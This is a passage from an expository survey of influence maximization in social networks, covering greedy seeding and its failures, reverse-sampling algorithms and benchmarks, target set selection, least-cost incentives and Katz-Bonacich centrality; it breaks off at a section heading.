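Using the same thresholds in every cascade is not enough. Suppose the seed sets A and B are disjoint and each puts a pressure of 0.5 on a node with threshold 0.8. The node adopts in the cascade from the union but in neither of the others. Mossel and Roch therefore add the seeds in stages, and in the last stage they replace the threshold θ with 1 − θ for one of the cascades. This changes no probabilities, since 1 − θ is also uniform on [0, 1]. The node now adopts in the cascade from A if θ is at most 0.5 and in the cascade from B if θ is at least 0.5, so it always adopts in at least one of them.

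The theorem also covers linear threshold models in which the weights into a node add up to more than 1, with the total pressure capped at 1. It also holds when the planner values some people's adoption more than others', as when a textbook publisher weights each teacher by class size. Returns still diminish if people can drop the behaviour, provided everyone draws a new threshold at every step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Higher order monotonicity and submodularity of influence in social networks*, conjectured that stronger versions of diminishing returns carry over from single nodes to the network in the same way, and proved this for networks without directed cycles.

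### Increasing returns

The guarantee fails if people respond more to the second adopting neighbour than to the first. The six-node network behaved this way when nodes with evenly split neighbours stayed at −1, so each node needed two adopting neighbours. Holding node 5 alone at +1 brought in no other nodes, but adding it when node 3 was already held at +1 raised the number of adopters from one to four.

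The greedy algorithm can do very badly under such a rule. For example, suppose the 100 members of a club all know one another, and each adopts only after two others have. Outside the club are Ann and a friend who copies whatever she does. With two seeds, the algorithm first picks Ann, because seeding her produces two adopters and seeding a club member produces only one. The second seed adds one more adopter, for a total of three, whereas seeding two club members would have led all 100 to adopt.

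No other fast method avoids the problem in general. Kempe and colleagues show that if the adoption rules can take any form, it is NP-hard to guarantee a spread within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε above 0. Their proof uses a very large group whose members adopt only if everyone on a certain list has, so if even one person on the list doesn't adopt, nobody in the group does. Finding seeds that get the whole list to adopt means solving the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

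Plausible adoption rules can also cause this trouble. Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, considered rules in which the second adopting neighbour has more effect than the first and each later one has less effect than the one before. They cite evidence of this pattern in viral marketing, on Twitter and in how communities form. For any fixed rule of this type, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best spread unless P = NP. This holds even if one adopting neighbour gives a 10% chance of adopting and two give 21%, although a rule with 10% and 20% could still have diminishing returns.

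These results concern worst-case networks, so the greedy algorithm may still do well on a particular one. But Schoenebeck and Tao report experiments by Angell and Schoenebeck in which a method that uses a network's division into communities found substantially better seeds. With diminishing returns, seeds placed close together mostly influence the same nodes, but with increasing returns it can be better to concentrate seeds in one part of the network before moving on to the next.

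### Negative weights

Negative influence causes a different failure, in which an extra seed can reduce the spread. Suppose Ann influences Carol with a weight of 1, Ben influences her with a weight of −1, and two other people copy Carol. With Ann as the only seed, Carol and her two followers adopt, for a total of four. If Ben is also a seed, his influence cancels Ann's, so Carol and her followers don't adopt and the total falls to two.

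Adding Ben to {Ann} therefore changes the spread by −2. If Bob is already a seed, Carol does not adopt even without Ben, so adding Ben to {Ann, Bob} changes the spread by +1. Ben adds more to the larger set, so the spread is not submodular. Delays in adopting never change who ends up adopting when weights are non-negative, but they can when some weights are negative, because Carol might adopt before an opponent does and then be unable to go back.

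Irfan and Ortiz note that, for this reason, the greedy algorithm's guarantee does not hold when some weights are negative. It therefore does not cover the greedy cascade method they tried on the Senate, where many weights between the parties are negative. The method may still find good seeds, but no theorem guarantees how close they are to the best.

Some cascade models are described as negative but have no negative weights, so they avoid the difficulty that such weights cause. In the model from *Online Learning and Optimization Under a New Linear-Threshold Model with Negative Influence* (2019), people can end up with either a positive or a negative opinion, but every link has a weight between 0 and 1. The expected number of people with a positive opinion is still monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies.

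## Choosing seeds in networks with millions of links

The greedy algorithm chooses k seeds from n nodes in k rounds, comparing up to n candidates in each round. Kempe and colleagues suggested averaging about 10,000 simulated cascades for each candidate, and each simulation may have to examine all m links. Tang, Xiao and Shi (2014), in *Influence Maximization*, therefore gave the running time as kmn times the number of simulations, and noted that the method takes days on networks with only a few thousand nodes and links.

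The social network Pokec has about 1.6 million users and 30.6 million links. Choosing 50 seeds there could take 2.5 × 10¹⁹ link checks, or about 800 years at a billion checks per second.

### Lazy evaluation

Because of diminishing returns, a node's gain (the amount it adds to the spread) in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The lazy greedy algorithm sorts the candidates by their most recently calculated gains and updates only the top one. If that node stays at the top, no other node can have a larger gain, so the algorithm selects it without updating the rest. Leskovec and colleagues introduced this method in 2007 under the name CELF.

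Suppose the algorithm has chosen nodes 3 and 6 in the six-node example, with the same weights as before, and needs a third seed. In the previous round, the gains were 11/6 for node 5, 5/3 for node 4, and 1/2 each for nodes 1 and 2. The algorithm recomputes the gains of nodes 5 and 4, which both fall to 1/3, and then that of node 1, which stays at 1/2. Node 2's gain cannot have risen above 1/2, so the algorithm picks node 1 without recomputing it.

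The savings are greater when most nodes have small gains, but the first round still has to evaluate every node. On Pokec, that round alone could take 16 years. Tang and colleagues observed that existing speed-ups with the greedy guarantee had the same worst-case running time as the original method and could not handle large networks.

### Reverse sampling

Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, avoid evaluating candidates one by one. They pick a random person and ask who could have influenced that person. Someone who often turns up in the answers is probably influential. The method has four steps:

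1. Pick a node at random, with every node equally likely.
2. Trace influence backwards from it. In the independent cascade model, this means following each incoming link with that link's probability of success, then doing the same at every node found. The sample consists of all these nodes, including the first.
3. Repeat the first two steps to collect many samples.
4. Choose the node that appears in the most samples and set those samples aside. Then choose the node that appears in the most remaining samples, and continue until there are k seeds.

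A seed set would have reached the starting node exactly when it contains at least one node in the sample. Since the starting node is random, a seed set S has probability σ(S)/n of sharing a node with, or covering, a sample. Multiplying the fraction of samples that S covers by n therefore estimates its spread. The method is much faster because the same samples can score any seed set. The number of covered samples has diminishing returns as seeds are added, so the greedy guarantee applies to the fourth step.

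Borgs and colleagues worked only with the independent cascade model. Tang and colleagues extended the method to a family of models that includes the linear threshold model. Tracing backwards is simpler in that model because each node picks at most one incoming link, so the trace never branches. The trace is the backward random walk from the previous section, but there are no seeds yet to stop it, so it ends only when it returns to a node it has visited or reaches a node that picked no link.

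In the six-node example, the weights into each node add up to 1, so every walk ends by revisiting a node. If the weights into node 4 added up to 0.7, a walk that reached node 4 would end there 30% of the time. The table gives six possible samples, which happen to start from six different nodes.

| Starting node | Walk | Nodes in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2, back to 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4, back to 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
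| 3 | 3, 2, back to 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 5, back to 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 6, back to 5 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 6, 4, 3, 1, back to 3 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

Node 3 appears in four samples, more than any other node, so it becomes the first seed. The samples that started at nodes 4 and 5 remain, and nodes 5 and 6 each appear in both. Choosing node 6 gives {3, 6}, which is one of the best pairs.

The estimates of spread are less accurate because six samples are too few. Node 3 covers four of the six samples, which gives an estimated spread of 4, but its true spread is 10/3. The pair covers all six, which gives an estimate of 6 instead of the true 31/6. The pair's estimate also tends to be too high because the algorithm chose these seeds for how well they covered these same samples.

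### How many samples to draw

The algorithm needs more samples when even the best seeds reach only a small part of the network, because most samples then contain none of those seeds. The best spread is unknown in advance, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing it.

Borgs and colleagues stop sampling once the total work reaches a limit proportional to k(m + n) log n/ε². When nodes have little influence, the samples are small and many fit within this limit, whereas when some nodes have a lot of influence, the samples are larger but fewer are enough. With probability 3/5, the resulting seeds achieve at least a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible spread, and repeating the procedure raises that probability. They also proved that any algorithm that guarantees a constant fraction of the best spread needs time at least proportional to m + n.

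Stopping after a fixed amount of work can distort the samples. Tang and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin until the first head, which gives more heads than tails half the time but more tails than heads only a quarter of the time. Borgs and colleagues' method compensates by setting the amount of work high, which makes it slow in practice.

Tang and colleagues' algorithm, TIM, instead fixes the number of samples before drawing them. Its first phase finds a lower bound on the best possible spread and uses it to calculate how many samples are enough. Its second phase draws that many new samples and chooses the seeds. With 50 seeds and ε = 0.2, TIM took less than an hour on a network with 41.6 million nodes and 1.4 billion links. At this value of ε, it guarantees only about 43% of the best possible spread, although the seeds it finds may do much better.

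TIM's successor, IMM, reuses the samples from the first phase when it chooses the seeds. According to *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018), this makes IMM considerably faster than TIM in practice, with a similar spread, although their theoretical running times are of the same order.

OPIM-C, published in 2018, draws samples in stages and tests its seeds on a separate set of samples. It stops once the test shows that the seeds are good enough. Using separate samples avoids the bias in the six-node example, which used the same six samples to choose the pair and to estimate its spread.

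### Removing the factor k

The time bounds for Borgs and colleagues' method and for TIM both grow in proportion to the number of seeds. This matters little for 50 seeds, but it could matter for a campaign that gives samples to thousands of people.

The 2014 conference version of Borgs and colleagues' paper gave a bound without the factor k. Tang and colleagues reported a gap in a proof and said that the bound should include k, and Borgs and colleagues corrected it in a later version. Seddighin explains the correction in a footnote to *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) and adds that the factor is necessary for that algorithm. The algorithm's guarantee can fall to roughly k^(−1/4) of the best spread if its budget grows only with the size of the network, apart from logarithmic factors.

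The factor comes from the number of possible seed sets, which is about nᵏ. The samples must estimate every set's spread accurately enough that a poor set does not look like a good one by chance. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of nᵏ, which is k log n.

Seddighin's proof that a smaller budget fails uses a network of separate rings. For example, suppose a network of 100 million people has one ring of a million people, 10,000 rings of 1,000 people each, and no other links. Each person in a ring always persuades the next. With 10,001 seeds, the best choice is one person in each ring, which reaches 11 million people.

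A backward search goes all the way round the ring it starts in. About one search in 100 starts in the large ring and takes a million steps, so a limit of 100 million steps allows about 10,000 searches. About 1,000 of these start in small rings, so the algorithm finds fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 small rings. Most of its other seeds are isolated people who appeared in the samples, and it reaches only about 2 million people. The same problem arises in the linear threshold model if each link in a ring has a weight of 1.

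Seddighin's algorithm avoids this by choosing seeds in phases. Within a phase, it picks seeds greedily from one set of samples and stops when the best remaining gain falls below half the phase's first gain. It then draws new samples and keeps only those that the existing seeds do not cover. In the example, the algorithm would choose someone in the large ring in the first phase and look for people elsewhere in later phases.

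The algorithm also limits the length of each search, because it could otherwise take a million steps before finding that a sample is already covered and should be discarded. With a limit just above 1,000 steps, the average search in the example takes only about 110 steps. The same total number of steps then allows about 900,000 searches. About 90,000 of these start in small rings, an average of nine per ring, so the algorithm finds nearly all the small rings.

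The right limit depends on the network, so the algorithm tries several, each about twice the one before. For each limit, it counts how many of a group of longer searches the existing seeds miss. If they miss too many, the limit would discard useful information, so the algorithm tries the next one.

This gives the 1 − 1/e − ε guarantee in time proportional to m + n, apart from factors that depend on ε and large powers of log n. One bound in the proof contains (log n)¹⁴, which exceeds 10¹⁸ when n is a million and the logarithm is base 2. Seddighin's result resolves a theoretical question that had been open for over a decade, but the bound does not suggest that the algorithm would be faster in practice.

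*Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) presents another way to remove the factor k, which Zhang found independently while working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Zhang credits Seddighin with the first such algorithm. Zhang's algorithm reserves up to a fraction ε/3 of the seed positions for random nodes, favouring those with many incoming links. A backward search can stop as soon as it meets one of these nodes, since the final seed set is sure to cover that sample. The searches that would take the most computation are the most likely to stop early. This reduction in work cancels the factor k, and reserving so few positions lowers the guarantee only slightly.

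Zhang's running time is proportional to (m + n)/ε³ times a single logarithm, while TIM's bound is roughly proportional to k(m + n)/ε² times a logarithm. If the constants were equal, Zhang's bound would be lower when k is greater than 1/ε, that is, for more than 10 seeds when ε = 0.1.

### When reverse sampling does not apply

Reverse sampling draws links at random before the cascade starts, which is impossible in some of the models from the previous section. For these models, Spaeh and colleagues developed a faster greedy method that needs only simulated cascades.

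Their algorithm adds many seeds in each round. It sets a minimum gain and removes every candidate below it. It then shuffles the remaining candidates and adds as many as it can from the start of the list while keeping their average gain above the minimum. It gradually lowers the minimum until it has k seeds. The number of rounds grows with (log n)² instead of k, which reduces the running time by a factor of almost k compared with the best earlier method for general models. The algorithm also works for the linear threshold model.

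Spaeh and colleagues also consider planners who have records of past cascades but no influence weights. Each record is a network of the paths a behaviour took as it spread. The spread of a seed set is the average number of people it would reach along the recorded paths. Their algorithm chooses seeds in time nearly proportional to the total size of the records, whereas the best earlier method could take n times as long. Planners don't have to estimate weights, but their records must show who influenced whom, which the Senate votes did not.

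Sampling is unnecessary for some networks with a simple structure. *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (Požar, 2026) gives an exact version of the greedy algorithm for the independent cascade model. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and the six-node network has treewidth 2.

The method divides the network into overlapping pieces. For each piece, it calculates the probability of every possible pattern of connections between the nodes shared with neighbouring pieces. It then combines these probabilities to calculate the exact spread of a seed set.

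To find every node's gain at once, Požar treats the probability p that a node v is a seed as a variable. The expected spread is then

(1 − p)σ(S) + pσ(S ∪ {v}).

This is linear in p, with slope equal to the node's gain, σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S). A standard technique for calculating derivatives finds the slopes for all nodes in about the time it takes to calculate the spread once.

For a fixed treewidth and number of seeds, the running time is proportional to the number of nodes. But it grows exponentially with the square of the treewidth, which makes the method impractical for densely connected social networks. The method runs the greedy algorithm exactly, but the greedy algorithm may not find the best seed set, which is NP-hard to find in this model even on trees.

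The table compares the methods, leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of the chosen precision.

| Method | Running time grows with | Linear threshold model? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with simulations | kmn | Yes |
| Borgs and colleagues | k(m + n) | No, independent cascade only |
| TIM | k(m + n) | Yes |
| Seddighin | m + n | No, independent cascade only |
| Zhang | m + n | Yes |
| Spaeh and colleagues, recorded cascades | Total size of the records | Uses records instead of a model |
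| Požar, exact greedy | kn for a fixed treewidth | No, independent cascade only |

### Benchmarks

Worst-case bounds do not show which algorithm works best on real networks. In 2017, Arora, Galhotra and Ranu tested the leading algorithms on a common platform and concluded that none was best in every respect.

Požar (2026) made a larger comparison in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, testing 19 versions of various algorithms on 263 combinations of network, link probabilities and number of seeds. The networks included Pokec, WikiTalk (2.4 million nodes) and a YouTube network (1.1 million nodes). All the tests used the independent cascade model, and Požar estimated the spread of each chosen seed set with 10,000 simulations.

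With ε = 0.1, IMM finished in only 125 of the 263 cases. In the others, it reached a limit of 8 million samples or 80 million entries in total, and returned seeds without its usual guarantee.

Some methods that approximate the spread with formulas did well. The simplest, ALE, scores each node by adding up the walks of up to three steps that start there, each weighted by the product of its link probabilities. It then picks the k nodes with the highest scores, ignoring overlap between them. It chose seeds in at most 0.71 seconds. ALE's seeds had a larger spread than those from a version of OPIM-C in 203 of the 257 cases where both finished.

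Another method, DMP, passes estimated probabilities of adoption along the links and takes some account of overlap. A version that looks several steps ahead was typically 20 times as fast as IMM in the cases where IMM finished. The two methods' spreads typically differed by less than 0.1%, except on one type of artificial network.

These methods have no guarantee, and some did poorly on certain networks. On a network of citations between physics papers, OPIM-C's seeds typically had a spread about 13% larger than ALE's. On Watts–Strogatz networks, where links are mostly between near neighbours and a few are random long-distance ones, looking further ahead made DMP worse. When link probabilities varied between people, looking five steps ahead typically achieved only 85% of the spread achieved by looking two steps ahead.

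The comparison with OPIM-C also depends on the settings. With ε = 0.1, OPIM-C can stop once it has confirmed that its seeds reach at least about 53% of the best possible spread, even if more samples would have led to better seeds. Požar did not adjust OPIM-C's precision to match the quality of ALE's seeds, so the results do not show how long OPIM-C would need to find seeds as good.

Link probabilities affected the running time too. On Pokec, OPIM-C took 43 times as long to choose 20 seeds when the probabilities varied between people as when each link's probability was 1 divided by the number of links into its target. For 500 seeds, it took 93 times as long. An algorithm's speed under one set of probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to its speed under another.

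Other researchers have trained neural networks to choose seeds. Požar left these methods out of the main comparison, partly because a method trained on some networks may do worse on others. It is also unclear how to count the training time, since a planner can train a method once and use it for many campaigns. Požar tried one of these methods, DeepIM, but could not reproduce the performance its developers reported in 2023.

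## Known thresholds: the smallest seed set and the cheapest incentives

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on averaging over random thresholds or random successes along the links. If the planner instead knows how many adopting neighbours each person needs, as in Granovetter's riot crowd, each seed set produces one definite cascade, which a computer can work out quickly. But choosing the seeds becomes much harder, because spread has diminishing returns only on average.

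When the thresholds are known, a planner can also try to convert everyone with as few seeds as possible. Computer scientists call this problem target set selection.

### Strict majorities and ties

Suppose that nobody in the six-node example has adopted yet, and that each node adopts permanently once more than half of its neighbours have. Every node then has a threshold of 2, because outer nodes have two neighbours and bridge nodes have three.

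The results are the same as those for held nodes when evenly split nodes did not change. The sets {1, 6} and {3, 4} convert no other nodes, {3, 5} ends with four adopters, and {1, 3, 5} converts every node.

No pair can convert the whole network, because the other four nodes would each need two links from earlier adopters, or eight links in all, and the network has only seven. A trio works exactly when it includes at least one of nodes 1 and 2 and at least one of nodes 5 and 6. If a triangle's two outer nodes are both left out of the seed set, each needs the other to adopt first, so neither adopts. Twelve of the 20 possible trios meet this condition, including {1, 2, 5}, which contains neither bridge node.

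If a node instead adopts once at least half of its neighbours have adopted, any pair with one node from each triangle, such as {1, 6}, is enough to convert everyone. These are the same nine pairs that leave only one stable outcome.

Letting people adopt on a tie cuts the answer from three seeds to two here, but the gap can be far larger. In a ring of 1,000 people, each with two neighbours, one seed converts everyone under the "at least half" rule. Under the strict-majority rule, a person adopts only after both neighbours have, so two adjacent people who are not seeds never adopt. The planner therefore has to seed every second person, or 500 in all. The two kinds of rule are easy to mix up. *Treewidth Governs the Complexity of Target Set Selection* (Ben-Zwi, Hermelin and colleagues, 2009) gives both. In the abstract, the number of adopting neighbours must exceed the threshold, but in the definition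 it only has to reach it.

### Greedy choices and hardness

Spread is not submodular under the strict-majority rule, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee no longer applies. In the six-node example, the algorithm still finds three seeds that work, but its first choice is arbitrary because each node on its own converts only itself.

On other networks the greedy algorithm can waste nearly all its seeds. Take again the club of 100 people who all know one another and who each adopt after two others have. Suppose 50 outsiders, who have no influence on the club, each adopt once three members have, and each outsider has a friend who copies her. Seeding two members would convert all 200 people. But the first member seeded brings in nobody, whereas an outsider brings in her friend, so the greedy algorithm seeds all 50 outsiders before it seeds two members, using 52 seeds in total.

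Kempe and colleagues' n^(1−ε) hardness result for arbitrary adoption rules also applies when a planner knows the thresholds and has a fixed number of seeds, because their proof needs only fixed thresholds. Any single seed already achieves at least 1/n of the best spread, so the result leaves little room for a better guarantee. Ben-Zwi and colleagues note that the hardness result holds even if all thresholds are equal and nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

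In *On the approximability of influence in social networks* (2008; journal version 2009), Ning Chen proved that no fast algorithm for target set selection can guarantee a seed set within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the smallest, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time. This factor eventually outgrows every power of log n but grows more slowly than any power of n. The difficulty remains if the planner wants to convert only a fixed share of the network, if everyone follows the majority of their neighbours, or if everyone has few neighbours.

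Needing only a few seeds doesn't help much either. If three are enough in a network of 1,000 people, a computer can try all 166 million trios, but the number of sets to try grows roughly as nᵏ for k seeds among n people. *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2014) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of n in its running time, even if it may return 2ᵏ seeds where k would do.

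### Networks with workable answers

Chen also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for trees. If every node has the same threshold, the problem can be solved on a tree in time proportional to the tree's size, a result that *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011) credits to Dreyer and Roberts.

Ben-Zwi and colleagues extended the tree result to networks of small treewidth. Their algorithm splits the network into pieces that share a few nodes, and finds the smallest seed set for each piece under every order in which the shared nodes might adopt. It has to track the order because one piece may need node u to adopt before node v while another needs v to adopt before u, in which case seeds that work in each piece separately would fail in the whole network. The running time is n^O(w) for treewidth w, and they show that the exponent almost certainly has to grow at least as fast as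 √w.

Ren and Bodlaender (2026), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs*, found a class of networks where the exponent stays fixed. They place the nodes on a circle, draw the links as straight lines, and let each link cross at most k others. The six-node network needs no crossings. The algorithm has to be given the drawing, which can be hard to find. Two people with many mutual friends are enough to force many crossings, which probably rules out most friendship networks.

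Ordering the nodes at random gives an upper bound on the number of seeds any network needs. If we seed each node that has fewer earlier neighbours than its threshold, every other node adopts when its turn comes. A node with d neighbours and threshold t becomes a seed with probability t/(d + 1), so the average number of seeds is the sum of t/(d + 1) over all nodes. For the six-node network under the strict-majority rule, this average is 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/4 = 11/3, so some order needs at most three seeds.

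Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues (2015), in *Optimizing Spread of Influence in Weighted Social Networks via Partial Incentives*, give a fast algorithm that always meets this limit, but we can't tell from the limit how much smaller the best set might be. For a related model, *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) uses a random search instead. The search starts with everyone as a seed and moves at random between sets that work, favouring small ones. If it favours them strongly enough, it eventually spends nearly all its time on the smallest sets.

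### Paying to lower thresholds

A free sample makes the person who receives it a seed, while a discount can simply reduce the number of adopting friends a person needs, say from five to three. In *Least-Cost Influence Maximization on Social Networks*, Günneç, Raghavan and Zhang (2020) study what they call the least-cost influence problem, which is to convert a given share of the population with the smallest total of such incentives.

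Cordasco and colleagues show how much partial incentives can save. Suppose 100 people all know one another, 98 of them have a threshold of 1, and the other two have a threshold of 99. Lowering a threshold by one costs 1, so buying someone's adoption outright costs as much as their threshold. A planner who can only buy adoptions outright must pay 99 for one of the two stubborn people, because each needs the other to adopt first. With partial incentives, the planner pays 1 to one of the easy people, which leads all 98 to adopt, and 1 to a stubborn person, for whom those 98 are now enough. The last person then adopts too, and the total cost is 2.

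The problem is no easier, however. Cordasco and colleagues prove that Chen's limit also applies to it by attaching a group of extra nodes to each person. Paying 1 to a particular node in the group sets off the others, and together they convert the person whatever her threshold. A partial incentive in this larger network therefore works like a seed, and the smallest total incentive equals the size of the smallest seed set in the original network. Trees are again an exception, since Günneç and colleagues solve the problem on them with a greedy method if the planner wants everyone to adopt and all of a person's neighbours have equal influence.

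### Choosing the order of adoption

Como, Durand and Fagnani (2026) treat seeds and discounts as two cases of one problem in *Intervention Problems in the Linear Threshold Model*. Person i adopts once the weight from adopting neighbours is at least θᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the total weight of all neighbours and θᵢ is a fraction. The planner can lower this threshold by hᵢ at a cost of Cᵢ(hᵢ). If any reduction costs the same flat fee, the planner may as well remove the whole threshold, which makes the person a seed. If the cost is proportional to the reduction, the planner faces the least-cost influence problem. Because no weight is negative, incentives that convert everyone when nobody has adopted also convert everyone from any other starting point.

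Their main step is to choose an order of adoption instead of a list of payments. Suppose people adopt one at a time in the order σ, and let wᵢ(σ) be the weight that person i receives from those who have already adopted. The planner pays for whatever is missing, so the total cost is

C(σ) = Σ Cᵢ(max{0, θᵢwᵢ − wᵢ(σ)}).

The cost of the cheapest intervention is the minimum over all orders of the nodes. A computer can quickly check all 720 orders of six nodes, but the problem is NP-complete in general.

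More is possible if influence is equal in both directions and costs are proportional with the same price for everyone. Each link then helps exactly one of its two ends, the one that adopts later. The total help is therefore the same in every order and equals the total weight of the links, W. The cost is

Σ θᵢwᵢ − W + (influence wasted on people who already had enough).

Under the strict-majority rule, the six thresholds add up to 12 and the network has seven links, so converting everyone costs at least 12 − 7 = 5. If the nodes adopt in numerical order, the planner pays them 2, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which totals this minimum. Buying the adoption of nodes 1, 3 and 5 outright costs 6, one more than the minimum, because the planner pays node 3's full threshold even though node 1's influence could have covered part of it.

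The formula also shows why the problem is easy on some networks. In a tree where every threshold is at least 1, the planner can start at any node and work outward. Each later node then has exactly one earlier neighbour, so the influence it receives never exceeds its threshold. If every node is linked to every other, converting them in order from the lowest threshold to the highest is optimal.

Reversing an order swaps each person's earlier and later neighbours, so an order is optimal for thresholds θᵢ exactly when its reverse is optimal for thresholds 1 − θᵢ. In the six-node example with thresholds 1 − θᵢ, outer nodes need no adopting neighbours and bridge nodes need one, so everyone adopts at no cost. Reversing any order that costs nothing with these thresholds gives an order that costs 5 with the original ones.

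For thresholds of exactly one half, Como and colleagues relate the cost to a new quantity, the oriented path number. This is the smallest number of paths that together use every link once and can be directed without creating a directed cycle. The six-node network needs three, such as 1–2–3–4–5–6, 1–3 and 4–6. The cheapest intervention costs half a unit per path, or 1.5 in total. A node with more later neighbours than earlier ones has to begin extra paths, and the planner also has to pay such nodes.

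Ties therefore matter much less than they did for seeds. If a node needs slightly more than half of its neighbours and the planner can pay any amount, a tiny payment settles each tie, and the cost stays close to 1.5. The cost is 5 only if incentives come in whole units, each replacing one neighbour.

Como and colleagues give exact answers for trees and complete networks, and in some cases for lines and rings. They run no numerical tests and leave approximate methods for other networks to future work.

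### Large networks known only from statistics

All these methods require knowing the network's links and everyone's threshold. *A Polyhedral Approach to Least Cost Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2022), which searches for exact solutions, notes that the usefulness of fixed thresholds depends on how well they are estimated. The approach of Cianfanelli, Messina and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* needs much less information. They sort people into types by number of incoming and outgoing links, threshold, and the cost of lowering that threshold, and the planner needs to know only how common each type is.

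They assume that the links are otherwise random. Let z be the share of links that lead to adopters. A person with k neighbours and threshold r then adopts with probability

Σ C(k, u) zᵘ(1 − z)ᵏ⁻ᵘ, summing u from r to k,

where C(k, u) is the number of ways to choose u of the k neighbours. If z is 0.3, someone with four neighbours and a threshold of 2 adopts with a probability of about 35%. Lowering her threshold to 1 raises this to 76%.

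Averaging over the types, with more weight on people whom many others watch, gives φ(z), the share of links that lead to adopters one step later. This adapts Granovetter's calculation to a network. The cascade stalls if φ(z) falls to z, so the planner has to keep φ(z) above z until nearly everyone has adopted.

The planner chooses what fraction of each type receives each size of incentive. Both the cost and φ(z) are linear in these fractions, so finding the cheapest choice is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its size depends on the number of types, not the number of people. The condition on φ applies to infinitely many values of z, so Cianfanelli and colleagues check it at evenly spaced points and require φ(z) to exceed z by a safety margin at each point. The solution gives the number of people of each type to pay, and the planner picks them at random within the type.

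With a large enough margin, the incentives provably work on almost all large random networks with the given statistics. As the points get closer together and the target approaches full adoption, the cost approaches the lowest possible for a planner who knows only these statistics. The proofs do not cover any particular real network, where friends of friends are often friends too.

They therefore tested the method on two real networks. The first, from the review site Epinions, has 26,588 people and 100,120 links. Each person's threshold was half their number of neighbours, rounded down, so people with one neighbour adopted unprompted. The simulated cascade reached the target of 90% adoption, as predicted from the statistics. The best seeding plan from the same kind of calculation worked faster but cost more.

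The second network was the power grid of the western United States, with 4,941 nodes and 6,594 links. The researchers drew each threshold at random between 1 and the node's number of neighbours, and aimed for 70% adoption. Over ten draws, their incentives cost about 25% less than those of Cordasco and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the full map of the network. But that algorithm was designed to convert the whole network, so part of the saving may come from the lower target.

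The tests also used a safety margin of 0.05, much smaller than the theorem requires. The theorem's margin grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours anyone has. For Epinions, with the spacing used in the test, it would be far above 1, which no solution could meet because z and φ(z) both lie between 0 and 1. A planner can still check directly whether φ(z) stays above z for a finished plan, but these two tests are the main evidence for using the method on real networks.

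## Graded actions: Katz-Bonacich centrality and the key player

In the models so far, each node either adopts a behaviour or doesn't. When behaviour comes in amounts, such as hours of study or burglaries a month, a planner may care about total activity. Ballester and colleagues modelled this case as a game and used it to find the key player, the person whose removal lowers total activity the most.

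### Effort and centrality

Each player i chooses an effort xᵢ of zero or more. In the simplest version of the game, the payoff is

uᵢ = αxᵢ − ½xᵢ² + a Σ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is 1 if players i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The first term is the private return to effort. The second is its cost, which rises faster than effort does. The third makes neighbours' efforts complements.

One more unit of effort changes the payoff by α − xᵢ + a Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ. The player does best where this equals zero, so her best response is

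xᵢ = α + a Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ.

In a stable outcome, all these equations hold at once. Let x be the list of efforts, G the matrix of links, I the identity matrix and **1** a list of ones. Then x = α**1** + aGx, and solving for x gives

x = α(I − aG)⁻¹**1** = α(**1** + aG**1** + a²G²**1** + ...).

The matrix Gᵏ records how many walks of k steps lead from each node to each other node. The series therefore counts every walk that starts at a node, discounting it by a factor of a for each step. This count is the node's Katz-Bonacich centrality, bᵢ, and each player's effort is αbᵢ. Sociologists had proposed the measure decades earlier as an index of status or power. The game gives a reason to choose it over other centrality measures, at least when payoffs have this form.

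Suppose α is 1 and the discount is 1/4 in the six-node example. An outer node has 1 walk of length 0, 2 of length 1, 5 of length 2 and 12 of length 3, so its centrality is 1 + 2/4 + 5/16 + 12/64 + ..., which sums to 16/7, or about 2.29. A bridge node's centrality is 20/7, or about 2.86. Each node's effort equals its centrality. For example, an outer node's neighbours exert 16/7 + 20/7 = 36/7 in total. A quarter of that is 9/7, and adding 1 gives 16/7, the outer node's own effort.

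Walks can revisit nodes, unlike the paths that determine spread in the linear threshold model, where a person adopts only once. Effort can keep feeding back. If the person at node 1 works harder, so does the person at node 2, which gives the first person a reason to work harder still.

The full game adds rivalry among all the players, as when burglars compete for the same houses. Its payoff is

uᵢ = αxᵢ − ½(β + γ)xᵢ² − γ Σ xᵢxⱼ + λ Σ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

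where the first sum runs over all the other players, β and γ are the strengths of the cost and the rivalry, and λ is the strength of the links. If X is total effort, the best response satisfies βxᵢ = (α − γX) + λ Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ. Rivalry lowers everyone's starting point by the same amount, so efforts remain proportional to centrality, now with a discount of λ/β. With B as the sum of all the centralities, the solution is xᵢ = αbᵢ/(β + γB).

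Adding a link always creates new walks, which raises B and therefore total effort. In the six-node example, a link between nodes 1 and 6 would raise total effort from 104/7 (about 14.9) to about 18.7.

### The eigenvalue condition

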